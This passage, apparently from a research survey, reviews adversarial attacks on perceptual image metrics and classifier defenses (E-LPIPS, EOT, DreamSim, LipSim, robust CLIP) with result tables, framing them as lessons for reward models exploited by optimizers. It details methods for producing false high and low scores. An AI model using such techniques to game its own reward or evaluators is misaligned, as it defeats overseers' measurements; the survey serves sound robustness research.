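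E-LPIPS had a 2AFC score of 69.16%, essentially the same as the LPIPS version it started from. An engineer who compared the two metrics only by their agreement with human choices would have missed that LPIPS was about five times easier to fool.

### Curvature around an image

Kettunen and colleagues also measured how evenly the metrics respond to tiny changes, much as Berardino and colleagues had done with eigen-distortions. Close to the original image, the distance behaves like a quadratic function of the change $\delta$:

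$$d(x_0+\delta,x_0)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^T H\,\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its condition number, $\kappa$, is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. As with eigen-distortions, a step in the least sensitive direction must be $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to reach the same distance. For LPIPS, $\kappa$ was about 112 million, so the step is about 10,600 times as long. For E-LPIPS, $\kappa$ was about 25,600, so the step is about 160 times as long.

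Suppose that a change averaging 0.01 gray levels per pixel in the most sensitive direction produces a certain LPIPS distance. By the quadratic approximation, LPIPS would give the same distance to a change of 106 levels, out of a possible 255, in its least sensitive direction. For E-LPIPS, the equivalent change is only 1.6 levels. This explains why an optimizer could change an image so much while barely increasing the LPIPS distance. The example is not a recipe for an attack, however, because the approximation breaks down long before a change reaches 106 levels.

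The comparison calls for caution because the E-LPIPS figure comes from a weakened version of the metric at low resolution and doesn't directly describe the full metric. Human vision is also much more sensitive to some changes than to others, so the ideal condition number is not 1, and a metric could respond very evenly and still be sensitive to the wrong things.

Kettunen and colleagues also optimized whole images against the metrics without trying to fool them. They first computed averages of similar-looking images, where the average is the image closest to the whole group under a given metric. Averages under E-LPIPS looked much more like the group than averages under LPIPS or pixel distance did, which suggests that E-LPIPS has fewer directions in which an image can change undetected. They also computed paths between pairs of images by optimizing eight intermediate frames, starting from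 random noise, to minimize the total squared distance between neighbors. Under pixel distance, the solution is a plain cross-fade. Under E-LPIPS, when the endpoints were adjacent video frames, many features moved or rotated into place instead of fading. LPIPS showed some of this but usually blended the images less well. The optimization was difficult, and Kettunen and colleagues presented the results only as a proof that such paths exist.

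### The same defense in image classifiers

Random transformations make a gradient attack harder in a way that can mislead researchers. If the model shifts or resizes the image differently each time, the gradient from one run is right for that run and possibly wrong for the next, so an attack that relies on single runs will fail even when the model is easy to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, dealt with this by averaging gradients over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

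$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_T\big[f(Tx)\big]=\mathbb E_T\big[\nabla_x f(Tx)\big]$$

Athalye and colleagues tested a defense that resized each image to a random size and then padded it with a random border. Its designers had attacked it with a small fixed set of these random patterns, which left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another group had protected a classifier with cropping, compression and other input transformations, and reported accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% too, by combining EOT with approximate gradients for the steps that lacked usable gradients.

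A larger range of random settings doesn't necessarily help a defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that an image that fools a model under a moderate number of settings often fools it under the rest. It recommends switching the randomness off before testing a defense, because an attack that still fails is probably broken. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested classifiers that combine predictions from several transformed copies of an image and found them less robust than expected against attacks designed for them.

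Kettunen and colleagues knew about EOT, and their attacks used full knowledge of the transformations in E-LPIPS. They suggested that averaging over random transformations helps a metric but not a classifier because an attacker must control more values to fool the metric. A classifier's answer depends only on its output layer, which may have a few hundred or a thousand values. E-LPIPS compares activations throughout the network, so an attacker has to influence all of them at once. They described their evidence for this as preliminary and offered no theoretical guarantee.

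The explanation fits missed changes best. The LPIPS distance is a sum of non-negative terms, so it stays small only if every layer's term does, and each extra layer further constrains the attacker. To cause a false alarm, the attacker can put the change in whichever layers are easiest to disturb. But LPIPS scales the activations at each position to unit length, which limits what any one position can add, so a very large distance still requires changes across much of the image.

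Averaging over random transformations appears to work for perceptual metrics and fail for classifiers partly because researchers measure success differently in the two cases. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a wrong label gets the highest score by any margin, whereas Kettunen and colleagues measured how much an attack could change a continuous distance. A defense that made every attack five times weaker would do well on their measure, but could still fail completely for a classifier if the remaining fifth was enough to change the label.

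### How much a better attack can change the result

Plain EOT isn't always a strong attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) built the best random-transformation classifier they could. It drew from a pool of 33 kinds of transformation, with settings tuned for robustness, and averaged the predictions. On Imagenette, a ten-category set of ordinary photographs, the classifier was 89% accurate without an attack and 85% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard package of automated attacks. Plain EOT cut its accuracy to 71%, and their improved attack cut it to 6%. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, plain EOT was nearly as good as the improved attack, with accuracy at 34% under plain EOT and 30% under the improved attack.

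Plain EOT averages the loss over random draws, but the classifier averages its predictions before choosing a label, so the attack optimizes a slightly wrong quantity. To improve the attack, Sitawarin and colleagues replaced this loss with one that uses the averaged outputs and has less noisy gradients. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections and used an optimizer that smooths its steps over several time scales. Changing the optimizer alone lowered the classifier's accuracy to 23%.

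E-LPIPS avoids the mismatch in the loss because its score is an average of distances, so the averaged gradient estimates the gradient of the score. Noise in that estimate still makes the attack harder. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than a thousand steps before its success leveled off. A similar optimizer might find larger errors in E-LPIPS than Kettunen and colleagues did, although the CIFAR-10 result shows that it might find very little more. Kettunen and colleagues' figures of 3.0 and 0.63 are therefore lower bounds on the damage an attacker could do.

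### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" and its re-evaluation

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) defended classifiers using an argument about layers very similar to that of E-LPIPS. Fort and Lakshminarayanan observed that when an attack makes a classifier label a dog as a car, predictions from the network's middle layers often still favor the dog. They trained a separate classifier on each of many layers and combined the predictions, so that an attacker would have to fool most of the layers at once. They also gave the network several copies of the image together, at different resolutions and with random noise, shifts and color changes.

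Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the usual average across layers with CrossMax, so that a few layers with badly wrong scores couldn't dominate. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining score across layers. It then takes a middle or lower-ranked score for each class, such as the third highest. Without any adversarial training, the classifier kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Images optimized to make the classifier predict a target category also looked like that category to people, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of robustness.

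A group led from ETH Zurich soon reported that a stronger attack cut the defense's accuracy to nearly zero, but the attack code had a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow to 160/255, which is easily visible. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) described how he found the error and reported that a larger version of the defense had more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack.

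The corrected evaluation, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), still found the defense much weaker than its designers had reported. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 test images as the attack improves. Each of the last three attacks builds on the one in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
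|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy that uses a plain average, then transfer the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over the randomness (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 after AutoAttack came from bypassing CrossMax. CrossMax's rule made gradients uninformative, so the attack worked better against a copy of the model that averaged its layers' predictions instead, and the resulting images also fooled the real model. This weakens the general argument that an attacker can't mislead many layers at once, but it doesn't refute the argument for E-LPIPS, because each layer's prediction in this defense is a short list of class scores, while E-LPIPS compares the activations themselves.

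Fort raised a different objection to counting these attacks as successes. He showed a lecture audience two of the altered images with a short list of possible labels, and people tended to choose the same wrong labels as the model. If a change within the budget makes a house look like a road to people, the classifier hasn't made an error by the human standard. But two images and a restricted list of labels are weak evidence, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked meaningful. They also noted that an earlier defense had produced similarly interpretable changes but offered little robustness. For the same reason, the smooth paths and plausible averages that E-LPIPS produces may not show that it is robust.

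### What later work found about metrics

No other group appears to have published a white-box attack on E-LPIPS, so the evidence for its robustness to direct attack still comes from its designers' own tests. *R-LPIPS* (2023), which introduced a robust version of LPIPS, described Kettunen and colleagues' study as the only earlier known work on the metric's robustness. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu tested E-LPIPS on images made to fool another metric. One set of these images reversed its judgment 21% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary LPIPS-VGG.

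Experiments on other metrics show that a transformation gives little protection on its own if the attacker knows about it. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of Image Quality*, tested defenses for seven metrics that rate an image without seeing an original. They used 14 attacks that raise the score and measured the shift as a share of each metric's range. Mirroring the image before scoring it cut the average shift from 60% to 10% when the attack ignored the defense, but the shift was 88% when the attacker included the mirroring in the gradient calculation. Random rotation and cropping were more effective against attackers who knew about them, with shifts of 19% and 22%. Each of these defenses scored a single transformed copy, whereas E-LPIPS averages over many. The advantage of random transformations may also be overstated, because the classifier results showed that noisy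 gradients can make a defense look stronger than it is.

The best independent evidence for self-ensembling comes from *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024), in which Kang, Zhang and colleagues trained a fast image generator to reproduce the outputs of a slow one. To save time, they built a version of LPIPS that compares the compressed codes inside the generator instead of finished images. It agreed with human judgments about as well as LPIPS did, but generators trained on it produced wavy, patchy artifacts. In a simpler test, they started from a random code and tried to recover a single target image by minimizing the distance to it. The optimization failed to converge. When they applied a fresh random transformation to both codes at each step, following E-LPIPS, it recovered the target almost perfectly.

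Kang and colleagues called the averaging critical for their compressed metric, which had more blind spots than ordinary LPIPS. Their optimizer had ended up in those blind spots even though it wasn't designed to search for them. But averaging only had to help the optimizer reach a known target, which a reward model lacks. Later ensembles of reward models mostly combined separately trained networks rather than transformed copies of one input.

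## 2022 to 2024: The attacks extend to other metrics and to ensembles

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen attacked only LPIPS and their own variant of it, which left open whether other metrics were as vulnerable. In 2023, Ghildyal and Liu attacked a wide range of metrics on the same images. They used the validation part of the LPIPS dataset, where five people had judged each triplet of a reference and two distorted copies. They kept only the 12,227 triplets on which all five agreed, so if an invisible change reverses a metric's ranking, the reversal is clearly an error.

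### Reversing unanimous judgments

The main attack takes the copy that the metric rates closer to the reference and changes it until the metric rates it farther away than the other copy. If $s$ is the attacked copy's distance from the reference and $s_o$ is the other copy's distance, the attack maximizes

$$\left(\frac{s_o}{s_o+s}-1\right)^2,$$

which grows as $s$ grows. It therefore looks for false low scores. The PGD version took up to 30 steps and could move no pixel by more than about 4 of 255 gray levels. Ghildyal and Liu chose this limit by inspecting the altered images themselves. They also ran a black-box attack that changes a single pixel and needs only the metric's output. It tries many candidate changes, then repeatedly combines and mutates the best ones.

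The table gives each metric's accuracy on the 12,227 triplets and how often each attack reversed its correct rankings. WaDIQaM is another neural network metric.

| Metric | Accuracy without attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | 100% | 31% |
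| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| Pixel distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |

More accurate metrics were not consistently more robust. LPIPS with AlexNet and DISTS were almost equally accurate, but PGD reversed LPIPS's judgments nearly four times as often. Pixel distance was the least accurate metric but one of the hardest for PGD to reverse. Robustness to one attack was also a poor predictor of robustness to another, since changing one pixel reversed DISTS's judgments three times as often as PGD did.

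Pixel distance holds up well against PGD because, if no pixel moves by more than 4 levels, the root-mean-square distance from the reference can't grow by more than 4 levels. PGD could therefore reverse only triplets in which the two copies were already almost equally far from the reference. A neural network has no such guaranteed limit, and a change of 4 levels can alter its output greatly.

These percentages depend heavily on how close the two copies were before the attack. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other datasets at 256 by 256 pixels. On PieAPP, where they kept only triplets with more than 85% of people on one side, PGD reversed DISTS 4% of the time and LPIPS (AlexNet) 73% of the time. On CLIC, a set of compressed images that they did not filter this way, the rates were 87% and 100%. Even pixel distance flipped on more than 99% of the CLIC triplets. The reversal rates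 are useful for comparing metrics on the same images, but the 21% rate for DISTS doesn't show how often it would resist the attack on other images.

Ghildyal and Liu report the experiment most relevant to reward models in an appendix. They reversed the attack to produce false high scores, altering the copy that people had unanimously rejected to make LPIPS rate it closer to the reference than the better copy. With the same number of steps and the same limit on pixel changes, this succeeded on 59.9% of the 11,303 triplets that LPIPS (AlexNet) had ranked correctly, compared with 78% for the original attack. They ran this version only on LPIPS with AlexNet, so it is unknown whether DISTS resists it as well as it resisted the original attack.

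The reversed attack is still much milder than reward hacking. The rejected copy only had to beat one competitor, and it looked about as bad after the attack as before.

### Moving pixels, and transfer to other metrics

PGD changes the brightness and color of pixels. Ghildyal and Liu also used a spatial attack, which moves pixels. It gives each pixel a small displacement and computes the new image by interpolating between neighboring pixels. The optimizer looks for displacements that reverse the metric's ranking while keeping neighboring displacements similar, so the image warps slightly and smoothly. Against LPIPS (AlexNet), this reversed 4,658 of the 11,303 correctly ranked triplets. Ghildyal and Liu then discarded every image with a large pixel change and any other in which they could see a difference, which left 2,726.

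They then tested other metrics on the same images. This is a test of transfer, because the attacker used the internals of LPIPS (AlexNet) and knew nothing about the metric under test. For a stronger test, they added 20 steps of PGD to the warped images, again aimed at LPIPS (AlexNet). The table shows how often each metric reversed a ranking it had originally got right.

| Metric | Spatial attack | PGD, 20 steps | Both |
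|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| WaDIQaM | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| PIM-5 | 31% | 34% | 39% |

PIM-5 was trained on consecutive video frames, without human judgments. Earlier tests had found it robust to small shifts of the whole image, but the spatial attack fooled it more often than it fooled any other metric in the benchmark.

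E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over random transformations, did much worse than LPIPS (VGG) on the warped images but better on the images that combined both attacks. On PieAPP, where Ghildyal and Liu transferred 635 images made with PGD alone, E-LPIPS reversed 1.4% of its correct rankings and LPIPS (VGG) reversed 11.4%. Averaging seems to have helped against changes in pixel values but not against warping. The weakness to warping is partly due to E-LPIPS giving both images the same random shift, which doesn't help it tolerate a shift of one relative to the other.

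That doesn't explain why E-LPIPS did worse than ordinary LPIPS on warped images, but noise may be part of the reason. E-LPIPS scores are estimates from random samples, so a close ranking can change between evaluations without any attack. Ten steps of PGD alone also reversed 21% of the rankings, the same rate as the spatial attack. Scoring the unaltered triplets twice would show how much of that 21% is noise. These images also don't directly test Kettunen and colleagues' finding that averaging makes false high scores harder to produce, because they were all made to produce false low scores and weren't optimized against E-LPIPS.

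Transfer tests can greatly overstate a metric's robustness, as the results for WaDIQaM show. Only 3% of its correct rankings changed on the warped images, the lowest rate in the table, but PGD reversed nearly all of its correct rankings when it could use WaDIQaM's own gradients. A low transfer rate means that the metric makes different mistakes from LPIPS, but not necessarily fewer. A policy trained with a reward model optimizes against that model directly, so resistance to transferred attacks is weak evidence that the reward model will withstand the optimization.

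### DreamSim joins three networks

LPIPS and DISTS each use one network, but Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) combined three in *DreamSim*. They wanted a metric that captures similarities in layout, pose and content, which metrics based on local color and texture tend to miss, and they collected a new set of human comparisons, NIGHTS, to train it. DreamSim passes each image through three large vision models, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, and joins their outputs into one list of numbers. The distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their lists.

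In *LipSim* (2023), Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues attacked DreamSim before proposing a more robust metric. They altered only the reference image in each NIGHTS triplet, not the two candidates. A budget capped the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 allows an average change of about a third of one gray level, far too small to see. The table shows each metric's agreement with people as the budget grows.

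| Metric | No attack | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.91% | 29.93% | 8.44% | 1.20% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.45% | 72.31% | 42.32% | 11.84% |
| DINO | 94.52% | 81.91% | 59.04% | 19.29% |
| DreamSim | 96.16% | 46.27% | 16.66% | 0.93% |

Without an attack, DreamSim agreed with people more often than any of the single networks. Under an attack with a budget of 0.5, it was right on fewer than half of the triplets, while DINO alone was still right on more than four in five. Combining the networks raised accuracy slightly but lost most of DINO's robustness.

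This result is unsurprising given how DreamSim combines the networks. An attacker can succeed by pushing the most fragile network far enough to outweigh the other two. If the three lists have equal length as vectors, the cosine similarity of the joined list is the average of the three separate similarities. Suppose each network rates the correct candidate closer by 0.10. An attack that moves CLIP's margin to −0.30 and lowers the other two to 0.08 gives an average of about −0.05, so DreamSim picks the wrong candidate even though two networks are still right.

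In this example, a majority vote would have kept the right answer, and so would a rule that trusts the most robust network. The experiment is therefore evidence against averaging with a fragile network, but it did not test other ways of combining scorers. The single networks in the table are also not identical to DreamSim's components, because Fu and colleagues trained the combined model as a whole on the human comparisons. Some of the lost robustness could come from that training.

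DINO's advantage was also limited to small changes. When Ghazanfari and colleagues instead allowed every pixel to move by 1% of its range, DINO's agreement fell to 14.91% and DreamSim's to 2.24%. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested a version of DINO without any training on human comparisons. It scored 90.2% on ordinary images and 1.1% when the attack could move each pixel by 4 gray levels. The networks in an ensemble of models like DINO would be harder to fool than DreamSim, but each would still be easy to fool with changes that people can hardly see.

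The choice of attack mattered as much here as it had for classifiers that use random transformations. The figures in the table come from APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. At a budget of 2, APGD left DreamSim with less than 1% agreement, while another gradient attack, which adds momentum to its steps, left it with 52.69%. The momentum attack had already reduced agreement to 52.85% at a budget of 1, so a researcher who used only that attack would have concluded that a larger budget does little further harm to DreamSim.

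An attack that alters the reference can move it away from the right candidate, toward the wrong one, or both, so it doesn't separate false high similarity scores from false low ones. Croce and colleagues prefer this setup because it affects both comparisons at once and resembles an attempt to slip an image past a content filter. Ghazanfari and colleagues also ran an attack in a single direction, changing 500 photographs, with a budget of 1, to push DreamSim's internal representation of each as far as possible from that of the original. The average distance between the original and its nearly identical copy rose to about 0.6, a value DreamSim normally gives to pictures of different things. False low similarity scores like these could help someone hide a copied image.

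### Metrics that score a single image

No-reference metrics rate how good an image looks without comparing it to an original. They resemble reward models more closely than LPIPS does, because reward models also have no known best output to compare against.

Attacks on them raise a problem that attacks on classifiers mostly avoid. A dog with some visible noise is still a dog, but a photograph with visible noise is a worse photograph, so a lower quality score may be correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, showed that a standard budget of 8 gray levels per pixel produced obvious noise. They therefore asked people to check every altered image. Their attack solves

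$$\max_x\ -D(x,x_0)+\lambda\,\big(f(x)-q_0\big)^2,$$

where $x_0$ is the starting image, $q_0$ is its average human rating, $f$ is the metric under attack, and $D$ is a second metric that estimates how visible the change is. A larger $\lambda$ allows a more visible change in return for a larger error.

The researchers attacked four no-reference metrics: BRISQUE, which uses hand-designed image statistics, CORNIA, which learns a codebook of small image patches, and two neural networks, Ma19 and UNIQUE. They used four choices of $D$, including LPIPS and DISTS, and 12 starting images. For each combination of metric, $D$ and image, they produced 32 versions with different values of $\lambda$. Fifteen people saw each version and its original for one second apiece and said whether the two looked different. From the versions that people failed to tell apart from the original 75% of the time, the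 researchers kept the one with the largest change in score for each combination. This gave 192 images that looked the same as their originals but received very different scores.

Before the attack, each metric's rank correlation with human ratings was at least 0.90. Across the originals and their altered copies together, it fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. The hand-designed metric failed along with the neural networks, so the weakness isn't specific to deep learning. The choice of $D$ made little difference. With only 12 starting images, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

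This attack pushes scores up or down, whichever gives the larger error for the least visible change. Scores were easier to raise for bad images and to lower for good ones, so the results include both false highs and false lows. In a simpler test, Zhang, Li and colleagues maximized the score with no limit on visible change. The resulting images had ugly, obvious distortions but scored higher on all four metrics. This is the closest parallel in this line of work to the overoptimized summaries that Stiennon and colleagues published. However, the test used a single starting image and doesn't show how the true score changes during optimization.

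The images made to fool one metric rarely fooled the others. When a different metric scored them, its correlation with human ratings usually stayed above 0.8 and never fell below 0.61. This looks promising for ensembles, since a metric that makes different mistakes could still score the image accurately. However, each of these attacks targeted a single metric, whereas an optimizer that trains against an ensemble attacks the combined score, as the attack on DreamSim did. The poor transfer may also be due more to the attacks than to the metrics. *SEGA* (2025) introduced a black-box attack designed to transfer between no-reference metrics. In one comparison, it shifted the target metric's scores by 14.1 points on average, compared with 7.3 for an earlier method.

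In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test, covering only false high scores. The group, which includes several of the Moscow researchers who had attacked VMAF, applied nine attacks to 15 metrics. Four were gradient attacks that change each image separately. Three were universal attacks, which compute a single pattern that raises the score of almost any image it is added to. The last two were designed to hide their changes, one by placing them in textured areas and the other by using Wang and Simoncelli's maximum differentiation method with pixel error as the fixed metric.

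The researchers rescaled every metric so that its scores on unaltered images ran from 0 to 1, then measured the average increase under attack. MANIQA, a metric built on a vision transformer, rose least, by 0.10. NIMA rose by 0.17 and RankIQA by 0.18. FPR rose by 2.59, more than two and a half times its normal range. FPR estimates what the undistorted original looked like and compares the image with that estimate, and Antsiferova and colleagues suspected that this unusual design made it vulnerable. A reward model can also give an optimized output a score far above any in its training data, which is an obvious warning sign if someone checks for it.

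No viewers rated the altered images in this study. The team estimated the drop in quality using SSIM and pixel error. The lack of ratings matters less for false high scores than for false low ones, because random-looking noise is very unlikely to improve a photograph. If the noise was visible, the true score fell while the metric's score rose, so the metric's error was larger than the measured increase.

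MANIQA ranked first because the universal patterns failed on it, and some even lowered its score. But under the standard gradient attack with ten steps, it had the fourth-largest shift of the 15 metrics. CLIP-IQA had the smallest shift under that attack, although its average over all nine attacks was middling. An optimizer with access to the metric's gradients would use the strongest attack available, so CLIP-IQA looks like the safer choice against such an optimizer.

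Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that many of the more robust metrics crop or resize the image before scoring it. For example, NIMA and RankIQA both shrink every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which may blur away part of the attacker's pattern. But the 15 metrics also differ in architecture, size and training data, and MetaIQA was among the most robust without cropping or resizing.

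## 2023 to 2025: Adversarial training and certified bounds for perceptual metrics

Of the metrics in those attacks, only E-LPIPS came with a defense. From 2023, researchers tried to make metrics more resistant, either by training them on attacked images or by using networks with a provable limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Both approaches help against small changes to an image, but to very different degrees. However, an optimizer applied to a reward model can rewrite an output completely, and only a few experiments on metrics allow changes that large.

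### Fitting LPIPS to attacked images

*R-LPIPS* applied adversarial training to LPIPS. At each training step, an attacker alters one of the two distorted patches, $x_0$, to make the predicted human choice as wrong as possible. Training then adjusts the metric to reduce the error on the altered patch:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(\mathcal G_\theta(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)),\,h\big)$$

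Here $w$ holds the channel weights, $\mathcal G_\theta$ is the small network that turns two distances into a probability, $h$ is the human choice and $\ell$ is the usual LPIPS loss.

R-LPIPS was modestly more robust than LPIPS. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 gray levels, average agreement with people across six kinds of distortion rose from 59.9% to 62.4%. The largest gain was on patches distorted by neural networks, where LPIPS scored 70.02% and R-LPIPS 75.17%, compared with about 83% for both without an attack. On colorized images, the score under attack fell slightly. One likely reason for the modest gain is that AlexNet, the underlying network, stays fixed. Training can give less weight to the channels that are easiest to disturb, but the attacker can still use the rest.

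Even these attacked scores are probably too high. Ghildyal and Liu's PGD attack had reversed 78% of LPIPS's correct rankings with changes half as large, although on a selected set of triplets. Croce and colleagues later retested R-LPIPS with the stronger APGD attack, changing the reference patch, rather than a candidate, by up to 4 gray levels. Agreement on the same dataset fell from 72.8% to 7.0%, so the attack reversed about nine in ten correct judgments. They had first enlarged the patches from 64 to 224 pixels on a side, which gave the attack more pixels to change, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

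R-LPIPS looked much better in a second test, which pushed the internal activations of a copy as far as possible from those of the original. Nearly all the copies were more than 0.5 from their originals under LPIPS, and well below 0.5 under R-LPIPS. But the two metrics don't share a scale, so these distances can't be compared directly. Halving every weight in LPIPS, for example, would divide every distance by four without changing which of two patches is closer to the original. Kettunen and colleagues had avoided this problem by dividing each distance by the metric's mean distance between images.

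### LipSim and its certificate

Ghazanfari and colleagues, who had also developed R-LPIPS, wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on the choice of attack. Their LipSim metric uses a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that its embedding (the list of numbers it outputs for an image) never moves farther than the image does:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert\le\lVert\delta\rVert$$

None of the network's 27 layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either. LipSim then scales each embedding to length 1, which could increase the distance between embeddings shorter than 1. To prevent this, it first adds a constant offset to lengthen the embeddings, and it gives no result for an image whose embedding is still shorter than 1. This never happened on NIGHTS, the dataset of human comparisons used to train DreamSim.

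Like DreamSim, LipSim defines distance as one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Suppose people consider candidate $x_b$ closer to the reference $x$ than candidate $x_w$. Because the embeddings have length 1, the margin by which the metric agrees is

$$M=d(x,x_w)-d(x,x_b)=\langle f(x),\,f(x_b)-f(x_w)\rangle.$$

If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reference, the inner product can fall by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$ times the length of $f(x_b)-f(x_w)$. The metric's choice therefore can't change as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is smaller than the certified radius

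$$R=\frac{M}{\lVert f(x_b)-f(x_w)\rVert}.$$

With a margin of 0.2 and embeddings 0.8 apart, the radius is 0.25. This passes a test with a budget of 36/255 (0.14) but not one with 72/255 (0.28). A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.25 averages about a sixth of a gray level per value.

The bound also limits false high scores. Altering a candidate by $\delta$ changes its distance from the reference by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert$, so in this example an attacker must change the worse candidate by at least 0.2 before it can win. But this protection is limited. A candidate at distance 0.5 has an embedding exactly 1 away from the reference's, so the guarantee can't rule out a change of length 1 that brings the distance to zero. A change of that length is invisible, at about two-thirds of a gray level per value.

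The guarantee reduces accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. DreamSim's three networks aren't 1-Lipschitz, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network, LipSim, to imitate DreamSim's embeddings and then fitted it to the NIGHTS comparisons. Without an attack, LipSim agreed with people 85.58% of the time, compared with 96.16% for DreamSim. Under an APGD attack with a budget of 2.0, LipSim's agreement fell to 72.20% and DreamSim's to 0.93%.

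The 72.20% score was measured against only one attack. Since $f(x)$ has length 1, the margin can't exceed the distance between the candidates' embeddings, so no certified radius can exceed 1. The certified scores cover much smaller budgets. The table lists them for three versions of LipSim, which differ in the margin required on each comparison during training.

| Score | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.4 | Margin 0.5 |
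|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.58% | 83.33% | 82.89% |
| Proved at 36/255 | 62.88% | 65.40% | 66.39% |
| Proved at 72/255 | 35.36% | 43.69% | 44.90% |
| Proved at 108/255 | 11.18% | 21.11% | 23.46% |

Requiring a larger margin makes more judgments provable but slightly lowers ordinary accuracy. The proved scores are far below the scores measured under attack. The first version has a proved score of 11.18% at a budget of 108/255 (about 0.42) but still scored 82.89% against APGD with a slightly larger budget of 0.5, so its true worst case lies somewhere in between.

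Better attacks have lowered LipSim's measured accuracy under attack, but they cannot lower its certified accuracy. Ghazanfari and colleagues reported 61.84% under attack at a budget of 3, and Croce and colleagues measured 46.6%, even though LipSim's clean score was higher in their test. In the original results, when each pixel could change by up to 3% of its range, LipSim scored 75.27% under plain PGD but only 15.19% under APGD.

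### Adversarial training of the whole image model

R-LPIPS adjusted only the weights on top of a fixed network. Croce and colleagues instead trained the image model itself, and they needed no human comparisons to do it. Their method, FARE, starts with a copy of CLIP and trains it so that an attacked image gets nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean image:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb E_x\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

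Two passes through ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 gray levels per pixel, were enough. The researchers then measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The table shows agreement with people on NIGHTS when APGD can alter the reference, first by up to 4 gray levels per pixel and then by a total length of up to 3. It uses the LipSim version trained with a margin of 0.2.

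| Metric | No attack | 4 gray levels per pixel | Total length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE) | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP (FARE), then fitted to NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 88.5% | 23.1% | 46.6% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |

Adversarial training raised agreement on clean inputs from 87.2% to 90.6%, although it usually lowers clean accuracy. Agreement also rose for DINO and for every version of CLIP that the researchers tried. They suspect that the training suppresses features that invisible changes can alter, leaving features closer to the ones people use. Clean accuracy did fall when they used the robust models to classify images. A related method that uses ImageNet's labels did even better on NIGHTS, with 92.3% without an attack and 81.9% under the first attack, but did worse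 on tasks less like ImageNet.

Earlier defenses had looked strong because the attacks used to test them were weak, so the researchers checked for this. Raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 left the 74.3% score unchanged and lowered the 66.1% score to 65.6%. A black-box attack that ignores gradients found no further errors. With a large enough perturbation budget, the score fell to zero, as it should when an attack works.

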